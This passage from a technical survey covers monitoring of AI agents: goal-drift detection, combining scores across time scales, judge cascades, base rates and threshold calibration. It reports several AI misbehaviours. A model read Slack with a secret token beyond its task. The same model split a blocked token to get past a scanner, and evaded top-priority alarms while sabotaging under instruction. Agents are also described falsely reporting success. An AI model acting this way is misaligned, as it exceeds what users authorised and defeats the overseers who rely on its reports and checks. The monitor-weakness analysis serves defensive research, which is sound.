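The CUSUM monitors described earlier missed slow goal drift because they compared each step with the one before. A language model can instead compare the run with what the user authorised. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor that checks at every step whether the run so far still matches the task the user delegated. It looks for cases where the agent exceeds its role, pursues a different goal, or relies on evidence that neither the user nor the environment supplied.

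Before the run starts, a language model turns the user's instruction into a list of things the agent has to accomplish, with the evidence that would show each one is complete. After each step, a language model fills in a fixed form, which includes whether the step fits the agent's role and whether it widens the scope of the task. The monitor marks an item as complete only if the step meets fixed criteria, so the agent's statement that it has finished isn't enough.

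Fixed formulas do the rest. They turn the form into three deviations between 0 and 1, for role (*r*), goal (*g*) and evidence (*e*), and combine them into a step score:

*u*ₜ = *α*ᵣ*r*ₜ + *α*₉*g*ₜ + *α*ₑ*e*ₜ + 0.25*φ*ₜ.

The three weights *α* add up to 1. The term *φ*ₜ is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.40, and then grows with the amounts by which they do. If all three are 0.5, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.54. The monitor also keeps a running total,

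*s*ₜ = *γs*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ,

where *γ* controls how quickly old deviations fade. Apart from a constant factor, this is the moving average with decay from the section on windows. An alarm follows if either *u*ₜ or *s*ₜ crosses its threshold, or if a further set of rules judges that the run needs intervention.

He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs of desktop work, financial analysis and queries of medical records. Of these, 80 were benign, 81 followed a benign run up to a known point and then drifted, and 87 looked consistent but left work unfinished, relied on weak evidence or continued after the task was complete. They used three language models in turn to fill in the forms.

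With GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B, the monitor's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) on the drifting runs exceeded 93% in all three domains. At least 95.8% of benign runs in each domain triggered no alarm. That minimum would correspond to one false alarm in 24 runs, and with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The drifting and benign runs were nearly equal in number, which makes precision, and therefore F1, higher than it would be where drift is rare.

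The monitor did much worse on runs that only looked consistent, with a median F1 of 18.2% across the nine combinations of model and domain, ranging from 0 to 98.4%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the monitor could detect that the work was complete and the agent was still acting. In financial and medical queries, the agent mostly reads and reasons, so careful checking looks much like pointless repetition. He and colleagues argue that changing the threshold can't solve this, because the transcript lacks the evidence to tell the two apart.

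For comparison, He and colleagues ran language-model judges that read one step, three steps or the full record. On runs that looked consistent but weren't, all three had F1 scores near zero, so more context didn't help. However, these judges assessed general safety, not whether the agent had kept to its task. In a separate test on completed runs, language models asked to score role, goal and evidence directly got AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.73 for the best measure based on single steps. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking about role, goal and evidence, and an operator could ask a model that reads the whole transcript about them too.

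Another test kept each run the same but gave the monitor a different task description. The monitor distinguished mismatched tasks from the original ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to almost 1. This is good evidence that it responds to the relation between run and task, not just to the run's length or style. Like any fixed reference, the list of requirements needs updating when the user changes the request.

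The main gap in the evidence is that the runs averaged only 7.9 steps, far too few to contain a drift over 100 steps. The running total could also behave differently in long runs because, unlike the CUSUM, it has no allowance to pull it back towards zero. If *γ* were 0.9, a steady, harmless step score of 0.05 would produce a total of 0.28 after eight steps and 0.50 in a long run. A threshold that suits eight-step runs could therefore cause false alarms in longer ones.

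Longer runs also require more computation, because the monitor calls a language model at every step and each call takes the earlier steps into account. In a 200-step run with 500 tokens per step, reading the transcript once takes 100,000 tokens, but rereading everything so far at each step takes about 10 million. Reusing the model's stored computation for text it has already read would reduce the work. Checking only every tenth step would too, but alarms would come later.

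## Combining scores from several time scales

Monitoring a run at several time scales produces several scores at every step, which may include sums over eight windows, a CUSUM, a probe's score and a language model's suspicion rating. The monitor needs a rule that combines these scores into one decision on whether to raise an alarm.

### Putting scores on one scale

These scores have different units, so the operator first has to make them comparable, usually by standardising each one on normal runs, as in the 200-step example. Naagarajan and Streif do this for three signals (the activation distance, tool errors, and the distance of a run's text from that of successful runs) and add up the results with equal weight. If low values of a signal indicate trouble, the operator has to reverse its sign before adding it. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), for example, subtracts a measure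 of how new each screen is to a computer-use agent, because an agent that stops reaching new screens may be stuck.

Standardising equalises the typical spread of the scores but not their extremes. The CUSUM scores that Dubey plots for real runs span twelve orders of magnitude, and scores like these would dominate an average. Ranking avoids this by replacing each score with the share of normal runs that reach a higher one, so 0.01 means the same thing for every signal. But ranks lose detail at the top. With 200 normal runs, every score above the highest in those runs gets the same rank.

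Both methods should use each run's highest score, because short windows have more chances than long ones to score high by luck.

### Any alarm, the highest score or the average

The simplest rule is to give each monitor its own threshold and raise an alarm when any monitor's score exceeds its threshold. If five independent monitors each raise false alarms on 1% of normal runs, together they raise false alarms on 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). To keep the total at 1%, each monitor's false alarm rate must be about 0.2%. If scores on normal runs follow a bell curve, this raises each threshold from 2.33 to 2.88 standard deviations above the mean. A fault that raises one monitor's score by 3 standard deviations then triggers that monitor 55% of the time instead of 75%.

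Comparing the highest standardised score with a single threshold is the same as applying that threshold to every time scale and raising an alarm if any score exceeds it. Separate thresholds let the operator allocate more of the permitted false alarms to the time scale where anomalies would do the most damage.

Averaging works better when many channels are moderately high than when one is very high. Suppose one of nine independent channels scores 5 and the rest score 0. The sum of nine normal scores has a standard deviation of √9 = 3, so dividing the sum by 3 gives 1.67, which is below the 1% threshold of 2.33. If all nine channels score 1.67, however, their rescaled sum is 5. The table shows how often each rule detects the trouble when the total false-alarm rate is 1%.

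| Expected scores | Average | Highest score | Both rules, 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in one channel | 25% | 97% | at least 96% |
| 2.89 in three channels | 71% | 82% | at least 73% |
| 1.67 in all nine | over 99% | 54% | at least 99% |

The squared scores add up to 25 in every row, so a rule weighted ideally for each pattern would detect all three equally well. An operator who doesn't know the pattern can run both rules, split the allowance equally between them, and lose little in any row.

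Correlation between scores lowers the false alarm rate of the five monitors but raises that of the nine-channel sum. If the five monitors' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the monitors raise false alarms on about 4.0% of normal runs instead of 4.9%, because the same runs trigger several of them. At a correlation of 0.9, the rate falls to about 2.2%. For the nine channels, a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance of the sum from 9 to 45, so a score of 5 in one channel shrinks to 0.75 when divided by the sum's standard deviation. A monitor that still divides by 3, the standard deviation for uncorrelated channels, would raise false alarms on 15% of normal runs instead of 1%. The operator can avoid both errors by computing the combined score on normal runs and setting the threshold from those scores, which already reflect the correlations, so there is no need to estimate them.

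Scores from different time scales are correlated when their windows share steps. Even when steps are independent, the sums over the last 8 and the last 16 steps have a correlation of √(8/16), or 0.71. The eight windows, which double in length from 1 to 128 steps, therefore carry less information than eight independent channels would. The next table applies both rules to the 200-step example, at the step where the evidence for each kind of trouble peaks.

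| | Highest of the eight windows | Average of the eight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 4 | 3.5 |
| Spike | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Loop of repeated errors | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Drift | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The highest score is a better default than the average for combining time scales. Each kind of anomaly stands out most in the window that fits it, and the average dilutes that window's score with seven others. The average falls short on the spike and the drift, even though the thresholds slightly favor it by letting it raise false alarms at least as often as the highest score at any one step.

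A monitor can also require two scores to agree before it raises an alarm, which generally helps when the scores produce different false alarms. Alarming when either score is high generally helps when they miss different failures. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compared these two approaches on a small grammar task, using one monitor based on a model's internal features and another based on a handwritten rule. The feature-based monitor raised some false alarms, and the handwritten rule raised none. Requiring both to agree removed the false alarms without losing any detections, while alarming on either was no better than using the feature-based monitor alone.

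### Learned weights in Dubey's tests

If the operator has a set of labelled failures, a logistic regression can learn how much weight to give each score. Dubey used one to combine the CUSUM monitor with a memoryless distance, and checked which of the 1,002 injected failures each detector caught.

| Detector that caught the failure | Failures | Share that the learned combination caught |
|---|---|---|
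| Both | 372 | 100% |
| CUSUM monitor only | 273 | 66% |
| Memoryless distance only | 57 | 79% |
| Neither | 300 | 1% |

Exactly one of the two detectors caught 330 of the failures, about a third. Two detectors with these detection rates would have disagreed on about 520 failures if their misses had been independent, so the potential gain from combining them is smaller than the 330 may suggest. By these figures, the combination caught about 600 failures, fewer than the 645 that the CUSUM monitor caught when used by itself.

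The combination ranked better on average, with an AUROC of 0.826 over eight datasets, compared with 0.802 for the CUSUM monitor and 0.807 for a distance based on the change from one step to the next. On seven of the eight datasets, however, it was no better than the stronger of the two detectors. Compared with the stronger detector on each dataset, its AUROC was 0.014 lower on average, and its detection rate was lower on all eight datasets, by an average of 0.14. The combination still had the highest average AUROC because each detector did badly on at least one dataset and the combination never did. Dubey recommends it for operators who don't know how long their agents' failures last. The detector that matches that duration is a better choice for operators who do know.

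The weights depended on how many steps remained after a failure began. The memoryless distance got 38% of the weight when many steps remained and 99% when few did. An operator therefore can't copy the weights from a deployment with different failures.

Weighting scores equally can make the combination much worse than its best component. On ATBench, an outside collection of runs labelled safe or unsafe, Dubey's CUSUM monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and the step-change distance had 0.457, slightly worse than guessing. Every equally weighted combination scored between 0.438 and 0.463. If scores follow a bell curve, adding an equal amount of independent noise to the better score would have lowered its AUROC only to about 0.7. The larger drop suggests that the step-change distance dominated the sum, which can happen when one score has more extreme values than the other.

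Dubey also tried three ways to add a new signal to the existing monitor. The signal is a set of nine checks on the content of tool results. "Content failures" here are corrupted or irrelevant tool results, and "behavioural failures" are problems such as loops.

| How the new signal joined | Content failures detected | Behavioural failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate gate | 27% → 58% | 74% → 79% |
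| Under a joint false-alarm budget | 27% → 45% | 74% → 73% |
| Through learned weights | 21% → 32% | 71% → 69% |

The gate did best and lost none of the earlier detections. But a gate can only add alarms, including false ones, so these detection rates alone don't show which method is better. A separate alarm is most justified when a check almost never fires on normal runs. Another of Dubey's checks, which tests whether a tool result has a form that the tool can return, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context. Its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.2%, so it uses almost none of the allowance.

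### More signals can make a monitor worse

Kumar and colleagues tested combinations of signals on 361 desktop tasks, 71 of which their agent failed. A logistic regression learned the weights.

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of output tokens | 0.802 |
| Output tokens and number of steps | 0.794 |
| Those two and three signs of trouble in the reasoning and actions | 0.797 |
| Those five and two measures of unusual step timing, length and screen change | 0.803 |
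| Those seven and one measure of surprising screens | 0.828 |
| All fourteen, including signals from the planning stage | 0.811 |

The drop in performance from using fourteen signals instead of eight was statistically significant (*p* = 0.014). Kumar and colleagues attribute such losses to highly correlated signals and a small sample. With only 71 failures, the regression can fit its weights to noise. The eight signals did not significantly outperform the token count alone (*p* = 0.101), so the gain from combining them is uncertain.

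The gain from combining measures also failed to appear in a weaker agent with 7 billion parameters, where adding the other measures to run length lowered the AUROC from 0.784 to 0.768. In a separate test, a regression on every available feature did worse than the best single signal for both agents, at 0.786 against 0.803 for the stronger one and 0.747 against 0.810 for the weaker one.

The combination helped more with live alarms. Kumar and colleagues standardised six signals, added them with equal weight and fed the sum into a CUSUM. With false alarms limited to 10% of successful runs, this combination detected 41% of failures, while a CUSUM of the token count detected 34%. At a limit of 20%, the figures were 56% and 38%. At 5%, the token count did slightly better, detecting 27% of failures while the combination detected 24%. The equal-weight version has no learned weights, so it has fewer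 ways to overfit.

Naagarajan and Streif found little difference between tuned and equal weights when combining three signals. On 165 runs, the combination had an AUROC of 0.859 with equal weights and 0.862 with weights tuned on labelled failures. But the best single signal, the text distance, had 0.857 on its own. With the successful runs held out of the reference set, the AUROC fell to 0.813 for the equal-weight combination and 0.805 for the text distance.

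The share of failures detected depended on how many false alarms the operator allows:

| False-alarm rate | Activation distance | Text distance | Equal-weight combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 49% | 58% |
| 10% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% | 67% | 79% | 71% |

The combination was clearly better only at the strictest setting. Only 21 of the runs were successful, so one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points.

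At the 10% setting, 46 of the 144 failures triggered only one of the two distances. The activation distance caught well-formed tool calls with invented order numbers, which look normal as text. The text distance caught short runs in which the agent handed the customer to a human at once, which gave the activations little time to depart from normal. An alarm on either distance would have caught 108 failures (75%), but with false alarms on up to 20% of successful runs. At that false-alarm rate, the text distance alone caught 79%. The number of failures that only one monitor caught is therefore poor evidence for combining monitors, unless the comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed.

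### What a judge misses and a step monitor catches

Language-model judges and numeric monitors use different evidence, so their errors should overlap less. Dubey measured this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts. The judge detected 55% of failures, with false alarms on 5% of normal cases. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent's goal had changed but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, all of which the step monitor caught in the same dataset.

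Advani, who also built Trajectory Guard, found a similar split in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studies agents that report success on a task they failed. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a classifier trained on features of the runs caught 72% of these false successes, while the strongest judge caught 13%. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when the agent confidently claimed completion. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.41, and each method caught some false successes that the other missed. A 75/25 weighted average of the two scores raised the AUROC from 0.834 for the classifier alone to 0.855. This gain is small given that a judge call takes about four seconds and the classifier takes about a millisecond.

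### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute scores everything, and one that uses more runs only on some cases. Kramár and colleagues combined their activation probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Flash decides the cases in between.

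To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every prompt to Flash. They then reassign prompts to the probe, working inward from the highest and lowest probe scores and at each step choosing the end that adds the least error per Flash call saved. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong. The procedure produces a curve showing the lowest error for each level of spending.

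The error is weighted so that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash alone had an error of 2.04%. The probe alone had an error of 2.64%, at less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's cost. The cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would have given an error of about 2.59%, so nearly all of the gain comes from choosing which prompts to send.

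These results are less precise than they look. The error bars overlap widely, and Kramár and colleagues traced the curve on the test data, which makes its lowest point look slightly better than it should. They also give two figures for the share of prompts that Flash processes at that point, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

The probe and Flash had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2% of attacks that used publicly known tricks, while Flash missed 9%. On attacks disguised as stories, Flash missed 21%, about half as many as the probe. In a cascade, Flash can correct the probe only on inputs that the probe scores between the two thresholds, so it can't catch a disguised attack that scores below the lower one.

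Dubey's results show how much a cascade depends on its second stage, the judge. In simulations with an assumed judge that detects 90% of failures, the cascade recovered 82% of the detections of a judge that reads every step, with 8% of the calls. With the judge's measured rates, the cascade still needed far fewer calls, but its recovery fell to 43%. If the judge has to confirm every alarm, the cascade also misses failures that only the judge or only the step monitor can detect. A judge that recognises 18% of corrupted contexts would dismiss most of the step monitor's correct alarms about them. It would also never see a changed goal that the step monitor had missed. An operator can catch more of these failures by accepting strong alarms from the step monitor without confirmation and also sending the judge a random sample of runs without alarms.

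The more expensive model can also intervene instead of giving a verdict. Kumar and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to correct the agent or make it replan when the CUSUM raised an alarm. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, the stronger model intervened in 38, and the agent completed 23. An agent that used the stronger model as its planner on all 70 tasks also completed 23, though not the same set. Because the two arms used different interventions, the equal totals don't show how well the alarm worked for selecting tasks.

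These agent results matter because the Gemini cascade scored user prompts, not runs. In a run, a cascade makes a decision at every step. If it sends 3% of steps to a judge, it calls the judge six times on average in a normal 200-step run. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of these calls and its errors are independent, about 26% of normal runs with six calls would have at least one false alarm. The operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate of the whole cascade on complete runs.

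### When a second score helps

Suppose trouble raises one standardised score by *d*₁ and a weaker one by *d*₂, and the two have a correlation of *ρ* in both normal and bad runs. Their sum, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, rises by

(*d*₁ + *d*₂) / √(2 + 2*ρ*).

Adding two scores with equal weight works better than using the stronger one (*d*₁) alone only if the weaker one (*d*₂) is strong enough. If the scores are uncorrelated, the weaker one needs at least 41% of the stronger one's strength. With a correlation of 0.5 it needs 73%, and with 0.8 it needs 90%. Below that level, adding the weaker score makes the monitor worse.

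Ideal weights can't make it worse, but they may not help either. With them, the combined score rises by

√[*d*₁² + (*d*₂ − *ρd*₁)² / (1 − *ρ*²)].

The second term is zero when *d*₂ = *ρd*₁, so a second score that is half as strong as the first and has a correlation of 0.5 with it adds nothing. The operator also has to estimate the weights from labelled failures, and with only a few dozen failures the estimation error can exceed the gain from combining the scores. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a related result for panels of language models. The best panel consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent, but a more varied panel with lower average accuracy can do better if they are correlated.

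An ensemble is therefore most useful when its members detect different kinds of trouble about equally well, or when the operator can't predict which kind will occur. Combining several time scales suits the second case, because a window that detects spikes well can barely detect a drift.

None of the studies cited here separates what an agent monitor gains from using several time scales from what it gains from using several signals. Dubey's CUSUM monitor and memoryless distance differ both in how they score a step and in how long that score counts. Kumar's six signals include single-step measures, a ten-step average and a count over the whole run so far, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test them by time scale. A clean test would sum the same per-step score over windows of different lengths, then compare the best single window with the combined windows at the same false-alarm rate per run.

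## Estimating how many alarms will be false

Someone or something has to respond to a monitor's alarms. A monitor's precision is the share of its alarms that point to a bad run. It depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are bad. When bad runs are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

### From rates to precision

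Suppose an operator monitors *N* runs, and a share *π* of them are bad. A monitor with detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F* raises *πDN* true alarms and (1 − *π*)*FN* false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels *N*:

precision = *πD* / [*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*].

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that will be false, based on how common bad runs are and how often the monitor flags bad and normal runs. Suppose 10 of a day's 10,000 runs are bad, and the monitor flags 80% of bad runs and 1% of normal ones. It catches 8 bad runs and raises about 100 false alarms on the 9,990 normal runs, so its precision is 8/108, or 7.4%. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes 18 hours.

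The ratio of true to false alarms shows what would help:

true alarms / false alarms = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] · [*D* / *F*].

The odds that a run is bad are 1 to 999 before an alarm, and an alarm from this monitor multiplies them by 80. Even if the monitor detected every bad run, only 9.1% of its alarms would be true at the same false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be true at 80% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. A statistical guarantee on the false-alarm rate therefore doesn't ensure useful precision.

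Raising the threshold also means catching fewer bad runs. If the scores of normal and bad runs follow bell curves with the same spread, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.04% before half the alarms are true, and at that threshold the detector catches only about 44% of bad runs. The operator would get four or five true alarms a day and about as many false ones.

### Rates per step, per run and per day

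If each step has a false-alarm rate *f* and steps are independent, a normal run of *n* steps has at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Steps in the run | Chance of a false alarm at 0.1% per step | Rate per step that gives 1% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 18% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% |

With 200 steps per run, the operator with 10,000 runs a day would have false alarms on about 1,800 normal runs a day. If the monitor still caught 8 bad runs, its precision would be 0.4%. Someone who put the 0.1% false alarm rate per step into Bayes' rule with the 0.1% base rate per run would get 44%, a hundred times too high, because the three rates in the formula must all be per step or all be per run.

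A daily count of false alarms depends on how many agents the operator runs as well as on the monitor's accuracy. The same monitor raises about 2,000 false alarms a day over two million steps, and would raise about 200 if the operator ran a tenth as many agents. The count determines how many reviewers the operator needs, but comparing it between operators requires knowing how many runs each one has.

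In practice, false alarms also cluster, because neighbouring steps resemble each other. If they came in bursts of ten, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would affect only 2% of 200-step runs.

### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that, contrary to earlier belief, the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition it tests for is.

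The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million come from intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
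|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

Losing 30% of the detections lowers precision by eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in false alarms reduces it to nearly zero. Axelsson then checked whether published detectors could reach 70% detection with one false alarm per 100,000 events. The anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high, but a few other systems came close to the target.

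The base rate was an educated guess, and the calculation treats ten records as one event and all intrusions as alike. Axelsson concedes that an intruder who impersonates a legitimate user would probably leave many more records. This matters for agents because the number of decisions depends on what the monitor judges. In the example above, it makes 10,000 decisions a day if it judges whole runs and two million if it judges steps.

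Later work mostly changed how people respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Axelsson and Sands (2006), in *Understanding Intrusion Detection through Visualization*, combined a Bayesian classifier with visual displays. O'Reilly's *Suppressing false alerts in data security* recommends better logs and more finely tuned detectors. These measures can raise *D*/*F* or make false alarms easier to handle, but they don't change how to calculate the share of alarms that are false.

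### Why a good AUROC can hide poor precision

Naagarajan and Streif applied Bayes' rule to their equal-weight combination of three signals, which detected 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate and 58% at a 5% rate. The last row of this table extends their calculation to the base rate in the 10,000-run example.

| Share of runs that fail | Precision at 10% false alarms | Precision at 5% false alarms |
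|---|---|---|
| 87% (their test runs) | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 25% | 38% |
| 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Only the first row comes from counting alarms. The false-alarm rates also depend on just 21 successful runs, the same ones that set the threshold. If the true false-alarm rate were 20% instead of 10%, precision at a 5% failure rate would be 14%. But ordinary task failures can be much more common than 5%. For an agent that fails 30% of its tasks, the setting with a 10% false-alarm rate would give a precision of 73%.

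The detector's AUROC is the same in every row because AUROC is based on comparing one bad run with one normal run at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. The monitor in the 10,000-run example would have an AUROC of about 0.99 if its scores followed bell curves. AUROC also averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The range below 1% contributes at most 0.01, so a monitor that detected nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

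Unlike AUROC, the F1 score includes precision, so a high share of bad runs in a benchmark inflates it. The example monitor would have an F1 of 88% on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs, but 14% in deployment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 for this reason and reports detection at a false-alarm rate below 10%, to represent a limited budget for human review. This makes monitors comparable, but 10% is a high false-alarm rate when misuse is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with that false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 1%, even if it caught every bad run.

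### How often deployed agents misbehave

Few base rates have been published, and most of them come from monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulated deployment on 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI had a model write a new final turn for each conversation, and its monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

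| Model | Flags at severity 1 or 2 | Flags at severity 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.46% | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.62% | 34 tasks (0.063%) |

If these were true base rates, a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 93% for Astra's minor misbehaviour and 5% for its serious misbehaviour. An operator therefore has to decide what counts as misbehaviour before estimating precision.

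A flag is not a confirmed case, though. The share of flagged tasks is *πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*, so the base rate is

*π* = (share flagged − *F*) / (*D* − *F*).

If the monitor caught 80% of real cases and raised no false alarms, Astra's 34 flags would imply a base rate of 0.078%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the implied base rate would fall to 0.016%, and four in five flags would be false. Some flags look genuine. In one case, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. At severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, the monitor's only flags have been false alarms or responses to synthetic tests. The percentages refer to final turns, so the rate for whole runs with many turns could be higher.

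Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged and a model then graded again, looking for harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The model found such harm, without an explicit request from the user, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those where a classifier approved them. Serious unrequested harm was therefore rare even among flagged sessions, but these percentages are not the pipeline's precision, because it may flag sessions for other reasons too.

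### What reviewers can handle

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, so the number of alarms will grow with use even if the rates stay constant.

Reviewers can also stop paying attention. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, and relied instead on studies of plant operators. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Anthropic has since run a related test with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through a session, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier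 blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were busy with another task and didn't know what the study measured, so trained reviewers who expect trouble should do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the classifier. Still, the decline within a session is a reason to limit how many alarms one person sees and to occasionally insert known bad runs to check whether reviewers notice them.

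### Ways to handle the false alarms

Ranking runs by score lets an operator fit the workload to the staff available. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector this way. The table shows ranking applied to the 10,000-run example, again with bell-curve scores. It also includes a second check that has the same error rates as the monitor but makes errors independently of it.

| What people review each day | Runs reviewed | Bad runs among them |
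|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 108 | 8 |
| 50 alarms chosen at random | 50 | 3.7 |
| The 50 highest-scoring runs | 50 | 7.1 |
| The 20 highest-scoring runs | 20 | 5.7 |
| Alarms that the second check confirms | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Ranking makes good use of reviewers' limited time, but a fixed quota is too large on a day without bad runs and too small when many runs suddenly go bad. Reviewers who rank a whole day's runs also see the worst ones too late to stop them. OpenAI instead assigns priorities to alarms as they arise, and top-priority alarms page the security team. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes avoided a top-priority alarm, so reviewers should also sample lower-priority alarms.

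The second check looks best in the table because its errors are assumed to be independent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how such a check performed in practice. A fast filter examines each risky tool call, and the same model then reasons about the calls that the filter flags. This second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The ratio *D*/*F* improved about 19-fold, but if one call in 10,000 were dangerous, precision would still be only 2%.

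Grouping repeated alarms saves work when they share a cause. Grouping the 2,000 daily false alarms at 0.1% per step by run would leave about 1,800 cases if the alarms were independent, but only about 200 if they came in bursts of ten. An operator can also group alarms across runs, for example when one broken tool affects a hundred runs. With either kind of grouping, a reviewer might dismiss a whole group that contains a real alarm.

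Low precision matters less if responding to a false alarm causes little disruption. At 7.4% precision, each true alarm comes with about 12 false ones, so an automatic response is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one bad outcome outweighs the harm of 12 unnecessary interventions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier blocks the action and the agent tries a safer approach. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, and a person takes over only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

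Even so, users may see refusals often. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 independently checked calls would include at least one false refusal. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a refusal. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but at the 0.4% rate, false alarms alone would cause refusals in 10% of sessions with about 26 checked calls each.

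OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more disruptive response, in which a monitor that follows the whole run pauses the session and alerts the user. The user can resume the session if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. If pauses are frequent, users could start clicking through them, as they do with permission requests.

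A persistent agent may also look for a way around an automatic refusal. After a scanner blocked an authentication token, the long-running model that OpenAI describes split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled it when the program ran. A monitor should therefore count repeated refusals as evidence about the run. Slow drift may contain no single action worth refusing, so an alarm from a long window usually calls for a pause or a human review instead.

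## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

Precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, so an operator has to know what rate a threshold will give on future runs. The operator can estimate this rate from past normal runs, but only by holding some of them out.

### Three sets of normal runs

The operator randomly divides the normal runs into three sets. The monitor learns what is normal from the first set, and the operator then freezes the monitor. The monitor scores every step in the second set, and the operator records only each run's highest score. The operator sets the threshold at a value that few of these scores exceed, such as the tenth highest of 1,000, and counts the false alarms on the third set. The operator needs bad runs only at the end, to measure the detection rate.

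A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the false-alarm rate per run depends on that score. Calibrating on single steps or windows instead controls the rate per step or window. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, missed its false-alarm target when its threshold was calibrated on single windows and met it after calibration on complete histories.

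Choosing the threshold on the test runs makes a monitor look better than it is. If an operator sets it at the highest score among 20 normal runs, none of those runs can trigger a false alarm, but the next normal run still has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of exceeding it. Trying several monitors on the same runs and reporting the best adds further bias, because the best result is partly due to chance. Gao guarded against both problems by fixing every threshold in advance and using the test set once.

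Related runs should stay in the same set. Ten attempts at one task resemble each other, so Gao counts them as one unit.

### How many normal runs a guarantee needs

The simplest guarantee requires the new run and the *n* calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any of *n* + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the *r*-th highest calibration score with probability at most *r*/(*n* + 1). For a 1% false-alarm rate, 99 normal runs are enough. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this rule for robots.

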